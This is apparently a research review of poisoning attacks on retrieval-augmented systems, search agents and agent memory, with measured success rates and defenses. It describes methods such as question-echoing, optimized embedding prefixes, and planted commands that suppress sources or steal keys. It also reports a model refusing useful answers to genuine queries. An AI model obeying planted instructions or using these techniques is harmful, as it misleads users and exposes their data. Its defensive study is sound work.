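# Single poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented systems: reach, persistence and defenses

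## Retrieval, agent memory and the measures of damage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by looking up documents and giving them to a language model as context. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as this week's news or a company's internal files. The documents come from a knowledge base, the full store that the system can search. If outsiders can write to that store, or if a contributor turns hostile, a single planted document can change what the system tells everyone else. Agents that keep notes between sessions can prolong the effect, because they may act on a note about the document weeks after reading it.

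The harm from a poisoned document depends on how often the system retrieves it, how often it then changes the model's output, and how long that effect lasts. Researchers measure these separately and sometimes use different names for them, so attack figures from different papers are hard to compare without definitions.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits each document into chunks, short pieces that it indexes and retrieves as units. An encoder model turns every chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a database stores these lists. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too. A component called the retriever scores chunks by comparing their embeddings with the question's, then returns the k best matches, known as the top-k. Many poisoning experiments set k to 5. Some systems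 first retrieve a longer list and pass it through a reranker, a second model that reorders the chunks. The language model then receives the question and the top-k and writes its answer.

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes retrieval-augmented generation in two steps. For a question q and a knowledge base D, the retriever R selects a set of documents D_q = R(q, D), and the generator G produces the answer y = G(q, D_q). The generator also has parametric knowledge, learned in training, so a retrieved claim competes with that knowledge as well as with the other retrieved texts.

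To be retrieved for a question, a planted chunk only has to outscore the weakest legitimate chunk that would otherwise make the top-k, however many millions of others the knowledge base holds. One document can also occupy several places in the index, because it can be split into several chunks. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, a 2026 review, notes that large chunks keep a planted passage coherent, while small ones isolate the false claim and, if they overlap, give it several chances of retrieval.

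Deep-research agents have no fixed index. They break a question into many web searches and write a report from the results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, point out that an attacker cannot predict those searches and has no guarantee that a given page will come up. The agents still retrieve and then answer, but a poisoned page is much less certain to be retrieved than in a system with a fixed index.

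### How agent memory works

Agent memory is a store that an agent writes to during its work and reads in later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle of retrieve, interact and write. At the start of a session, the memory system looks up stored entries that match the new task. The agent then does the task, reading emails or calling other tools. Afterwards, the memory system stores a record of the session, often as extracted facts or a summary, and the next session starts from the changed store.

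An agent with memory can save new records based on what it reads, whereas ordinary RAG answers questions without changing the knowledge base. A hostile document that the agent opens once may therefore leave behind a derived copy, which is a summary, extracted fact, skill or other record made from it.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. An attacker puts a payment instruction, marked as valid only until June 30, into a supplier's onboarding PDF. The agent reviews the file on May 30 and stores the payment details as a supplier preference, but leaves out the expiry date. On July 13 it processes an invoice, recalls the preference and sends the money to an obsolete account. A filter on the July input would not have caught the attack, because that input contained nothing hostile.

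*Bad Memory* (2026) compares prompt injection to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets hostile code to run in a website visitor's browser. It likens ordinary prompt injection to the reflected form, where the code arrives with a particular request, and injection through memory to the stored form, where the website saves the code and serves it to later visitors.

Undoing the damage is harder than causing it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds later stages to the cycle, in which a system updates, forgets, audits and rolls back what it has stored. Only 27 of the 435 works it surveys offer any form of rollback.

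### Poisoned documents: false claims and hidden instructions

A poisoned document is one that somebody plants or alters to make the system give a false answer or take an unwanted action. In most experiments the attacker can add text but cannot change the retriever, the language model or the existing documents. Zhang and colleagues instead studied short additions to Reddit threads and other pages that agents already retrieve. The attacker's aim need not be a factual error, and Arzanipour and colleagues include attacks that force a brand name or phrase into answers.

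Planted text can be either misinformation or an instruction. Misinformation is a false statement that works if the model treats it as evidence. A planted instruction, usually called prompt injection, is a command addressed to the model. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and uses only declarative misinformation in its attack. The distinction matters for defense because a filter that detects commands will miss a false claim written as ordinary prose, and a command contains little for a fact-checker to check.

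Memory makes the distinction between false statements and instructions somewhat less clear. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an email misstates a user's preference about forwarding invoices. The false statement works as a standing instruction once the agent has stored it as a preference.

### Two conditions for success

A poisoned document puts its claim into an answer only if the retriever returns it and the model adopts it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. In one of its tests, the retriever always returned planted copies of the question, but these produced the attacker's answer on only 3% of questions. Strings optimized to steer the model, which the retriever did not return, did so on 2%. False passages written only to persuade the model succeeded on 69% of questions, and the retriever returned about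 half of these passages without further help, so an attacker does not always have to work on both conditions.

A system can retrieve a planted document without giving the attacker's answer. Lu and colleagues compared five attacks on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia. Under every attack, the system retrieved at least one planted document for every question, but the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the attacker's answer to between 32% and 88% of questions, depending on the attack. *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, a 2026 study of an attack that uses many planted documents, found a similar gap with real user queries. With a knowledge base of two million documents, the system retrieved planted text for about 59% of queries and gave the attacker's answer for 24%.

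Some studies measure only the first condition, retrieval. Arzanipour and colleagues define a poisoning attack as successful once the retriever returns a planted document. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also measure only retrieval, and say so. Retrieval rates set an upper limit on how many answers can repeat the planted claim.

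They do not cap every kind of harm, since a planted document can also push genuine evidence out of the top-k. The effect of a single document looks small. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, Sung and colleagues found that a retriever combining word matching with a statistical measure of meaning returned relevant evidence for 66.3% of questions in a clean knowledge base. One planted document per question lowered that to 64.7%, and five lowered it to 54.7%.

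Attacks on agents with memory require an extra step, because the malicious content must first get into the memory store. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. In 59.6% of those, the agent later recalled it, adopted it and produced the harmful result. The full attack succeeded in 50.3% of all cases. A test confined to one session would miss this sequence, so *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures writing and later retrieval as separate phases.

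### Four measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested questions or tasks on which the system does what the attacker wanted. Studies differ in how they count a success. Zou and colleagues count an answer as a success if it contains the attacker's chosen string. Lu and colleagues ask a language model to judge, and exclude questions on which the clean system already gave the attacker's answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, count a success only if the planted document reaches the top five results and a judge model finds that the answer endorses it.

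Even a carefully measured attack success rate (ASR) can overstate the number of correct answers lost. Zhao and colleagues report an ASR of 82% on 100 Natural Questions targets. Their system had answered 66 of these correctly before the attack, and the attack succeeded on 52 of those 66 (78.8%). The other 30 successes were on questions the system had not answered correctly before the attack.

The write budget is the number of documents an attacker can add, counted either per target question or in total. These two counts can differ a hundredfold, and an attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the write budget.

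The blast radius is the set of questions, users, tasks and stores that one poisoned document affects. ASR does not measure this, because the experimenter picks the target questions in advance. Zhang and colleagues come closer with recurrence, the share of a group of related questions for which an agent retrieves a given page. Recurrence measures only retrieval, so a page can score highly even if the text an attacker added to it has no effect on the model's answers.

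Persistence is how long a poisoned document keeps affecting outputs, including after its removal. Yang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for later retrieval of the entry that first stored the poison, and call the poison's spread into new or rewritten entries "propagation". This report uses "persistence" for both because a wrong answer affects the user the same way whichever entry produced it.

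### "One document per question" can mean a hundred documents

Papers often give the write budget as one document per question, not per knowledge base. If an experiment has 100 target questions and puts all its planted documents into a shared index, the index contains 100 planted documents, and a search for one question can return documents planted for others.

The experiments of Lu and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their index for Natural Questions held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 clean passages, compared with about 2.7 million passages in the full collection, so the attacker had written 44 to 47% of the index. With their own attack, planted documents filled an average of 2.35 of the top five places (47%). At most one of these could have been written for the question being asked, so more than half of the planted documents that reached the model targeted other questions.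 Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their retrieval figures count any planted document, and they warn against reading the results as measurements on the full collection.

Sung and colleagues tested both arrangements, with five planted documents per question:

| Benchmark | Planted share, one target at a time | Planted share, all targets together |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.10% | 22.45% |
| NFCorpus | 0.14% | 30.77% |

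On SciFact, a standard word-matching retriever still found relevant evidence for 74% of questions when the only planted documents in the index were the five for the question being asked. This fell to 55% when the index held the planted documents for all the questions.

Zhao and colleagues offer a better test of a single document. They planted exactly one document for each question they attacked, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They also tested 100 unrelated questions, and none retrieved a planted document.

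Both groups also tested AuthChain, an earlier attack that supports a false answer with an invented chain of evidence, against Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. It succeeded on 58% of questions in the study by Zhao and colleagues and on 80% in the crowded index of Lu and colleagues. The index may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups used different retrievers and judges, and the one-document version of PoisonedRAG did slightly worse in the crowded index (30%) than in the study by Zhao and colleagues (34%). Still, a success rate from a small shared index is weak evidence about how one document would perform in a large knowledge base.

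### Estimating total damage

A rough estimate of the total harm follows from the two conditions:

expected wrong answers = the sum, over all days, of (questions asked × chance of retrieval × chance of adoption once retrieved)

Zhang and colleagues likewise calculate the chance that a single report mentions the attacker's product by multiplying the chance that the agent receives the altered page by the chance that the report mentions the product if the agent receives that page.

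In a hypothetical case, a company's assistant answers 1,000 questions a day, and 2% of them, or 20, retrieve a poisoned document. The model adopts the false claim in half of those, which gives 10 wrong answers a day and 300 after 30 days. If somebody removes the document after three days and nothing derived from it remains, the total is 30.

In this example, a more persuasive document could at most double the damage, because the model already adopts the claim half the time. Wider retrieval could in principle multiply it by 50. ASR on chosen targets is a poor measure of how widely a document is retrieved. A document with a 90% ASR on one question that users ask twice a day would cause 54 wrong answers over the same 30 days, far fewer than the less persuasive but more widely retrieved document would cause.

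The attack success rate (ASR) in a full RAG test already includes retrieval, so multiplying it by a retrieval rate counts retrieval twice. The rates should also come from questions that users ask, and they can change from day to day as people add competing documents or engineers replace the retriever. The estimate also gives equal weight to all wrong answers, although a misdirected payment does more harm than a wrong episode count for a television series.

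For an agent with memory, the damage estimate starts with the chance that the poisoned content enters the store, then sums over the later sessions in which the agent might recall it. Sessions after the original document is deleted still count if a derived copy remains in memory.

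## Who can add a document and how long it stays

In the hypothetical company at the end of the last section, removing the poisoned document after three days instead of 30 prevented 270 of 300 wrong answers. How soon a poisoned document is removed depends on who notices the false entry and has permission to change it, and on how the system reads the source. Correcting the source has no effect while the system still holds the old copy.

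| Source | Who can add text | Who can correct or remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Almost anyone, usually a volunteer editor |
| A forum such as Reddit | Almost anyone with an account | The poster, the moderators or the platform |
| An ordinary website | Its owner, though anyone can start a new site | Its owner or hosting company |
| Shared company files | Staff and partners who can save files there | The file's owner, others with editing rights or an administrator |
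| A mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | The recipient or an administrator |

Wikipedia is easy to vandalize, but a reader who spots an error can easily undo it. Only the owner of a website can correct a false page there, although a search engine can stop listing the page. An attacker needs some access to add a document to a company's internal systems, but can put text in an employee's mailbox by sending an email.

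### Live pages, search indexes and snapshots

Some systems fetch a page when the question arrives, so planted text works from the moment it is published until somebody removes it. Others search an index that a crawler or a syncing program updates from time to time. Planted text starts to affect their answers only after an update, and once somebody removes it from the source, it continues to affect them until the next update. Still others load a snapshot, a copy of an entire source as it stood on one date. A false entry that somebody corrects before the copy is made never reaches the system, but one still present then stays until the operator loads a newer copy.

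Suppose a false edit survives on a page for two hours and the source publishes a snapshot every 15 days, or 360 hours. If the attacker edits at a random time, the edit has a 1 in 180 chance of being on the page when the snapshot is taken. If it is captured, a system that loads each new snapshot would use the false text for 360 hours. On average that comes to two hours of exposure per edit, the same as for a system that reads the page live. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot is taken could get the full 360 hours from almost every attempt.

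### The Wikipedia snapshot estimate

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated how often false edits to Wikipedia could be timed to appear in a snapshot. They studied training data, but a RAG knowledge base loaded from the same snapshots would contain the same false edits.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia took one on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each snapshot took nearly a day and copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. Wikimedia, the organization behind the site, published the progress. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use past snapshots to predict when an article would be copied, usually to within half an hour. They could reconstruct the true times only to within a similar margin, so they assumed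 a total error of about an hour.

To estimate how long a malicious edit survives, they collected all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reverts by the wording of editors' comments, and measured the time between each revert and the edit before it. About half of the reverts came within five minutes, but roughly 32% took more than an hour and 10% took more than a day.

A malicious edit misses the snapshot if it comes after the copying, or if it comes so early that an editor reverts it first. The estimate combines the two:

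share of articles poisoned = the average, over all articles, of (1 if the edit comes before the copying, otherwise 0) × (chance that no editor reverts it before the copying)

Carlini and colleagues tried moving the edits earlier or later relative to the predicted times, and the best setting gave 6.5%. They counted an edit as successful only if it came before the earliest possible copying time and survived until the latest possible one. This conservative rule helps explain why the result is so far below 32%.

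The 6.5% is an average success rate for one attempt per article. Nobody could poison that share of Wikipedia at once, because the site blocks accounts and limits how fast they can edit, but repeated attempts on a single article should succeed more often. The study included no test edits, and its revert times cover only edits that somebody caught. A false claim that looks plausible may last much longer. Zhang and colleagues cite the "Zhemao hoaxes", hundreds of invented articles about Russian history that one editor wrote on Chinese Wikipedia and that went unnoticed for more than a decade.

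Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 had a higher estimate than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. A small edition takes less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the snapshot procedure. They calculated that if Wikimedia copied the articles in random order over 24 hours, 89.5% of them would be safe from a malicious edit that lasts the average 2.5 hours. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reverts that trusted editors make in the meantime. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The paper reports no change to the procedure, and it is unclear whether one has followed. The 6.5% figure, which describes the English Wikipedia of 2021 and 2022, may therefore not hold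 today.

### Company files and mail

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. The attacker was an ordinary employee who could save a file and share it with colleagues but had no rights over the victim's other files.

In their example, a manager's report shows rising jacket sales, and a saleswoman plants a second report in which sales are falling. When the planted report contained only the false figures, Copilot presented both versions with a link to each, so the director who had asked could see the conflict. When it also contained an instruction to disregard other documents, Copilot gave only the false figures. A further instruction removed the link to the source. Another, which labeled the content confidential, made Copilot refuse to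 answer, so the director could not get the genuine figures either.

The planted files took effect within minutes. With 100 legitimate documents on the topic, one planted file suppressed the others after 74 seconds. Hiding the source took 213 seconds, and blocking the answer took 284. With 500 legitimate documents and five planted ones, suppression took 336 seconds. The tests did not measure what share of employees' questions such a file would affect.

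After the attacker deleted the file, Copilot kept repeating its figures for about 42 seconds, with a link that no longer worked. When the attacker erased the false text but kept the file, Copilot repeated the figures for about 74 seconds. Legitimate files stayed longer, for about 164 seconds after deletion. RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to an index that Copilot refreshed only periodically. If someone has saved the false answer in a new report, that copy remains after the original file is deleted.

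The delay can be far longer than a minute in other setups. Justin_Gaultier (2024), in the forum thread *Sharepoint*, described a deleted file that still appeared in search results on a SharePoint system with several libraries and more than 50,000 documents. Another user replied that rebuilding the index could take hours or days, but Justin_Gaultier had already waited a week. Zeeshan (2025), in *Copilot Agent Still Providing Responses After SharePoint Permissions Changed*, reported an agent that kept answering from documents after users had lost access to them. These are two individual complaints and don't establish a typical delay.

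A planted file can also work faster than Microsoft's stated schedules suggest. A June 2024 reply in *Copilot Semantic Index Data Refresh*, a thread started by user 3132132 (2023), quotes the company's documentation. According to it, Copilot's index picks up new files on shared sites once a day, and changes to files already in the index immediately. RoyChowdhury and colleagues saw new files change the answers within minutes.

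It is unclear whether Microsoft has fixed the behavior. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, an article for the company whose chief executive supervised the research, says Microsoft contacted the team but mentions no patch. A Microsoft notice for July 2026 says Copilot will stop showing users their recently opened files from sites where an administrator has restricted discovery, but this would not stop the attack in *ConfusedPilot*, which used a file the victim was entitled to read on an ordinary site. For outside sources that a company connects to Copilot, Microsoft warns that it may detect a deletion late. A faster method, in which the source reports each change, was still in development in July 2026, according to Microsoft's *Improved content freshness using Copilot connectors with webhooks-led notifications* (2025).

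Permissions limit how far a planted file can spread. Microsoft states that Copilot's organization-wide index returns a file only to users who already have access to it, so a file in a private folder cannot mislead the whole company. In the same documentation, Microsoft announced a personal index that would include each user's emails. Outsiders can get content into Copilot by email. PupuWeb, a secondary source, describes EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker steal company data through Copilot by sending a single email that the recipient did not have to open. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025.

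### Search agents on the open web

Search agents often read pages that strangers can edit. Zhang and colleagues put 176 questions, mostly about products, services and advice, to three open-source research agents. Sites with user-written content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved. Such sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent.

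Moderators can remove a planted comment only if they notice it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long planted comments survive. After a draft of their paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks, and the moderators changed their rules. In response, the researchers ran a simulation with 460 questions about supplements. The agent received the altered search result for 21.5% of the questions and recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

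Two other studies from 2026 guaranteed that the planted page would be available to the agent and examined what happened next. For *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *MemSecBench*, wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each of 13 models answered every question once with genuine Google results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for 308 cases per model. The altered pages replaced the first result or the first three, and an attack counted as successful if the model recommended the attacker's product or service.

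Overall success ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. The kind of manipulation mattered a great deal:

| Manipulation | Planted results | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statements in a page | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search snippet above a neutral page | 1 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
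| Page that poses as an institution | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Pages that seem to agree independently | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Pages linked by a chain of citations | 3 | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden commands almost never worked, whereas false evidence often did. In *ConfusedPilot* two years earlier, the false report had worked only with a command. Newer models may have learned to ignore commands in retrieved text, but the two studies also used different systems and tasks, which could explain the difference.

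A model with a low attack success rate can also be less useful. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked two of the most resistant models to recommend add-on skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to give a useful answer in all ten cases, even when the search results were genuine. GPT-5.4 mini, against which only 0.8% of the main attacks had succeeded, answered well in all ten cases with genuine results. But when three planted pages promoted an invented skill, it gave the command to install that skill in all ten.

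Long research reports were more vulnerable. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. They placed these among the material available to two open-source agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and ran each framework with three models. They counted an attack as successful only if the report endorsed the false conclusion as its own. No report did so without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Three documents raised the rate to 61.0%, and five did not raise it further.

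The planted document's position in the search results made almost no difference. Its apparent source mattered more. Three documents styled as research papers misled the agent in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for three styled as social media posts. Timing had the largest effect. The agent adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the planted material arrived before the research began, and in 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. This was probably because the agent did no further research that could have turned up contrary evidence.

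The models could recognize these documents as false when asked to check them, but still relied on them when writing reports. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, including the three that ran the agents, all judged it misleading. Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, although the researchers had to supply the documents as local files.

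Both studies tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, so their results allow a rough comparison. In Chen and colleagues' study, three pages linked by citations misled it on 32% of questions. In the other study, three paper-style documents misled it on 60 to 65% of tasks, depending on the framework. A model's resistance therefore depends heavily on the task and the software around it. Models may also be less likely to recommend an unknown brand than to repeat an invented research finding. Neither figure predicts how often an attack would work on the live web, where the planted page must first appear in search results. Both studies also used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

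An agent with live web access may answer without opening any page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a football player's current club. In 53.6% of the cases in which GPT-5.6 Luna used its own web search, it opened no page and relied on snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. Asked whether Alex Chriss was still the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened no page and said yes, five months after his successor had taken over.

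Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models the same fixed set of search results. The share of cases in which the model opened no page ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Answers based on snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. Harder questions might account for part of that gap, so the researchers also tested the models with the right page in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed an outdated claim in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page itself, and in none when the page was in the prompt.

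The study did not plant any false text, and Chen and colleagues found that a false snippet alone rarely worked. However, their model usually received the page's text along with the snippet, so it could compare the claim with the page. A model that never opens the page cannot do this. If a moderator deletes a planted comment, the snippet can also keep showing it until the search engine updates its index. Even an agent that tries to open the page may be unable to, because Reddit blocks simple automated requests. The three open-source agents that Zhang and colleagues tested therefore worked by default from Reddit snippets of about 25 words.

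## How one document gets retrieved

In a fixed index, unlike on the live web, the retriever scores every chunk against the question in the same way each time. The score is usually the cosine similarity between the question's embedding u and the chunk's embedding v:

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between a query and a chunk is close to 1 when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. To be retrieved, a planted chunk only has to score higher than the lowest-scoring genuine chunk in the top-k. The score doesn't measure whether the chunk is true.

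### Competition from genuine documents

A large knowledge base protects against a poisoned document only if it contains many good matches for the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested 100 questions in each of 11 collections, planting one document per question. The retriever returned five documents, so they measured the competition by how similar the fifth-best legitimate document was to the question. In NFCorpus, a small medical collection, this similarity averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, which holds 8.8 million web passages, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. Across the 11 collections, size had no visible correlation with the attack's success.

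Adding documents to a single collection makes a planted document a little less likely to be retrieved, since some of the added documents will be relevant to the question. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) enlarged a collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages, and the share of questions for which a planted document reached the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%.

Retrievers can also prefer a passage that does not contain the answer. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi et al., 2025) found that embedding-based retrievers favor short texts, repeated names, literal matches with the question and relevant material near the start. When the retrievers had to choose between a passage with the answer and a synthetic one that combined several of these features but lacked the answer, they chose the one with the answer in fewer than 10% of cases.

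A retriever's scores also depend on what it learned in training. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers and found that all of them favored passages naming an answer the model treated as likely, even when the passage stated a wrong relation. A planted passage that promotes an implausible answer may therefore score slightly lower.

### Echoing the question

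The simplest way to raise a document's score is to repeat the expected question in it. Sung and colleagues did this in the one-document test described earlier. The planted document reached the top ten for every question on SciFact and for 88.9% of those on NFCorpus.

An attacker can get a document retrieved without knowing the exact question. For each of 162 longer SciFact questions, Sung and colleagues planted five documents that each contained a few of the question's words, chosen at random, plus unrelated attack text. At least one planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions when each document contained two of the words, and for 89.5% when each contained four.

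Echoing the question works less well when the rest of the chunk is off topic, because the embedding reflects the whole chunk. The document that Chang and colleagues planted consisted mostly of a command to answer "yes" to everything. Without an added opening, it never reached the top five in any collection. With up to 20 tokens (words or word pieces) of the question copied in front, it reached the top five for only about 20% of questions in ArguAna, a collection of arguments. Those questions average 193 words, so the copied part probably covered too little of each one.

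### Optimizing the text

An attacker can also search for wording that brings the text's embedding closer to the question's. A program tries many variations, measures the similarity of each and keeps the best. Some methods require the embedding model's internal parameters, but Chang and colleagues needed only to send the model text and see the resulting embeddings, a service several companies sell. Their method cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

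An optimized opening of five to ten tokens was enough for near-perfect retrieval on most of the 11 collections. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, about 15 tokens usually gave more than 80% retrieval. In the same study's test of eight embedding models on a collection of financial questions, larger and newer models were no safer. The planted document reached the top five for every question with seven of the models and for 90% of questions with OpenAI's.

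These results assume that the attacker knows which embedding model the system uses. When the system used OpenAI's model, openings optimized for other models reached the top five for at most 30% of questions. Openings optimized for OpenAI's model reached the top five for an average of 74% of questions across all eight models, including OpenAI's own.

On-topic text sometimes needs little added text to be retrieved. In a test on Natural Questions that used false passages instead of commands, a two-token opening matched the 58% attack success rate (ASR) of copying the entire question. But on-topic text is not always retrieved. When Qian added a sentence containing a false answer to the top-ranked genuine passage for each question, only 38.2% of the altered passages reached the top ten. That share was 84.6% when Qian optimized the passage's wording before adding the sentence.

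Chang and colleagues also planted single emails in a real Enron mailbox and had agents answer ten common questions about it. The agents often reworded the questions before searching. In one task, an email that merely echoed the original question reached the top five in 56% of searches, while optimized emails always did.

Outcomes after retrieval varied far more. With an optimized opening plus the question, a command to run code that steals login keys succeeded in 80% of trials when several GPT-4o agents worked together, but in 2% when a single agent did the task. Newer models may also resist such commands better, as the search-agent tests in the previous section suggest. The retrieval results are less likely to become outdated, because they do not depend on the model that writes the answer.

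### Chunking and reworded questions

Many attacks optimize a document as a whole, but the retriever scores its chunks separately. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of the similarity survives the split:

signal retention = similarity of the best chunk / similarity of the whole document

Three earlier attacks kept a median of 30 to 34% of their similarity with chunks of 128 characters (about 20 words), and roughly 70% with chunks of 512 characters. A newer attack called CRCP, in which each part of the document makes the false claim on its own, kept 81% with the smaller chunks and 95% with the larger ones.

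*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* found almost no difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. The two results are compatible, since even 512 tokens is several times the size of the largest chunk in the other study. A short planted passage will usually fit intact in a 512-token chunk.

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write planted texts of at most 40 tokens. They cut each text at a random point and rewarded the model if either piece still worked alone. They also rewarded it for texts that worked for several wordings of the same question. They then placed one text per question inside a longer document. The target system split this document into chunks of 128 tokens, and the answering model received the top three chunks.

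On questions about the Harry Potter books, Confundo achieved an attack success rate (ASR) of 88% against Llama 3 8B, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best of the four earlier attacks tested. Larger chunks weakened Confundo slightly because they surrounded the short planted text with more unrelated material. Without the training for splits and rewordings, the retriever still returned planted text for 91% of questions, but the ASR fell to 59%, probably because some of the retrieved fragments no longer contained the false answer.

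When users reworded the questions, Confundo's attack success rate fell by only 7 points, while the earlier attacks lost a further 40 to 50%. Published success rates for those earlier attacks usually assume that the user types the exact question the attacker expected, so they may be far too high for real use. Chang and colleagues found that rewording reduced their attack's retrieval by less than 10 points on most collections, and that optimizing for several wordings at once restored it. An attacker can also use this approach to target different questions.

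### Keyword, embedding and graph retrieval

Some systems search by keywords instead of embeddings. The standard method, BM25, scores a chunk by the question words it contains, with more weight for rare words and less credit for each additional repeat of a word. Graph retrieval follows connections between related documents. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* compared BM25, embeddings and graph retrieval across 432 combinations of settings, using 100 pairs of similar questions from two benchmarks.

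Planted text reached the top-k results most often with BM25. On average, the rate was 17 percentage points lower with graph retrieval and 4 points lower with embeddings. The attack success rate was also lower than with BM25, by 14.3 points with graph retrieval and 7.3 points with embeddings. The advantage over BM25 was clearest on MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, whose questions require evidence from several documents, systems often retrieved planted text whichever method they used.

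BM25 was at a disadvantage in this test because every planted passage opened with a sentence that contained the question. *RAGuard* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a different attack, in which a language model rewrote genuine passages to change their meaning but kept most of the keywords. That attack succeeded on at most 1.1% of questions with BM25 and on 2.9 to 10.1% with an ordinary embedding-based retriever, though some of these rates came from as few as 33 questions.

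Combining keyword search with embedding search helps when the attacker has optimized for only one of them. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a simple combination blocked every attack that used pairs of documents optimized against an embedding model. Combining them is a weaker defense against text that scores well on both. Hu and colleagues rewarded their generator for keyword overlap and for similarity under three embedding models. All six retrievers they tested, including BM25 and a combined system, retrieved the resulting texts almost every time.

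Retrieving more passages (a larger k) can bring in planted text, but also more genuine text. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, raising k from 2 to 5 made planted text 9.2 points more likely to reach the model. Even so, k was not among the five settings with the largest effect on attack success rate. The increase did the most harm when the retriever already ranked planted text highly.

The same study tested a system that searches two copies of a collection in separate databases. Adding a clean second database lowered the ASR by 4.4 points on average because its genuine passages competed with the planted one. Poisoning the second database too raised the ASR by 6.2 points, more than canceling the benefit. A company could accidentally poison both databases by copying a shared folder that contains the planted passage into two indexes.

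### Reranking

Many planted documents that pass the first search fail at the reranker. The retriever compares two embeddings that it computed separately, whereas a typical reranker reads the question and the chunk together and favors passages that answer the question directly. Nie and colleagues tested four attacks on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, first in a system with only a retriever and then in one that also used chunking and reranking:

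| Attack | ASR, retriever only | ASR, with chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2% | 13.3% |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2% | 15.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3% | 32.2% |
| CRCP | 92.8% | 92.2% |

Because the second system added both chunking and reranking, the table cannot show how much each contributed. The high starting figures also warrant some caution. With only a retriever, GPT-4o's responses under the PoisonedRAG attack contained the correct answer on 32.6% of questions and matched the attacker's answer on 88.2%. If both rates cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses must have counted as both correct and successfully attacked.

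CRCP shows that reranking offers much less protection once an attacker prepares for it. Planted text optimized only for the first search had an attack success rate (ASR) of 14.2% in the full system, close to that of the older attacks. Optimizing the text for chunking and reranking as well raised the ASR to 92.2%.

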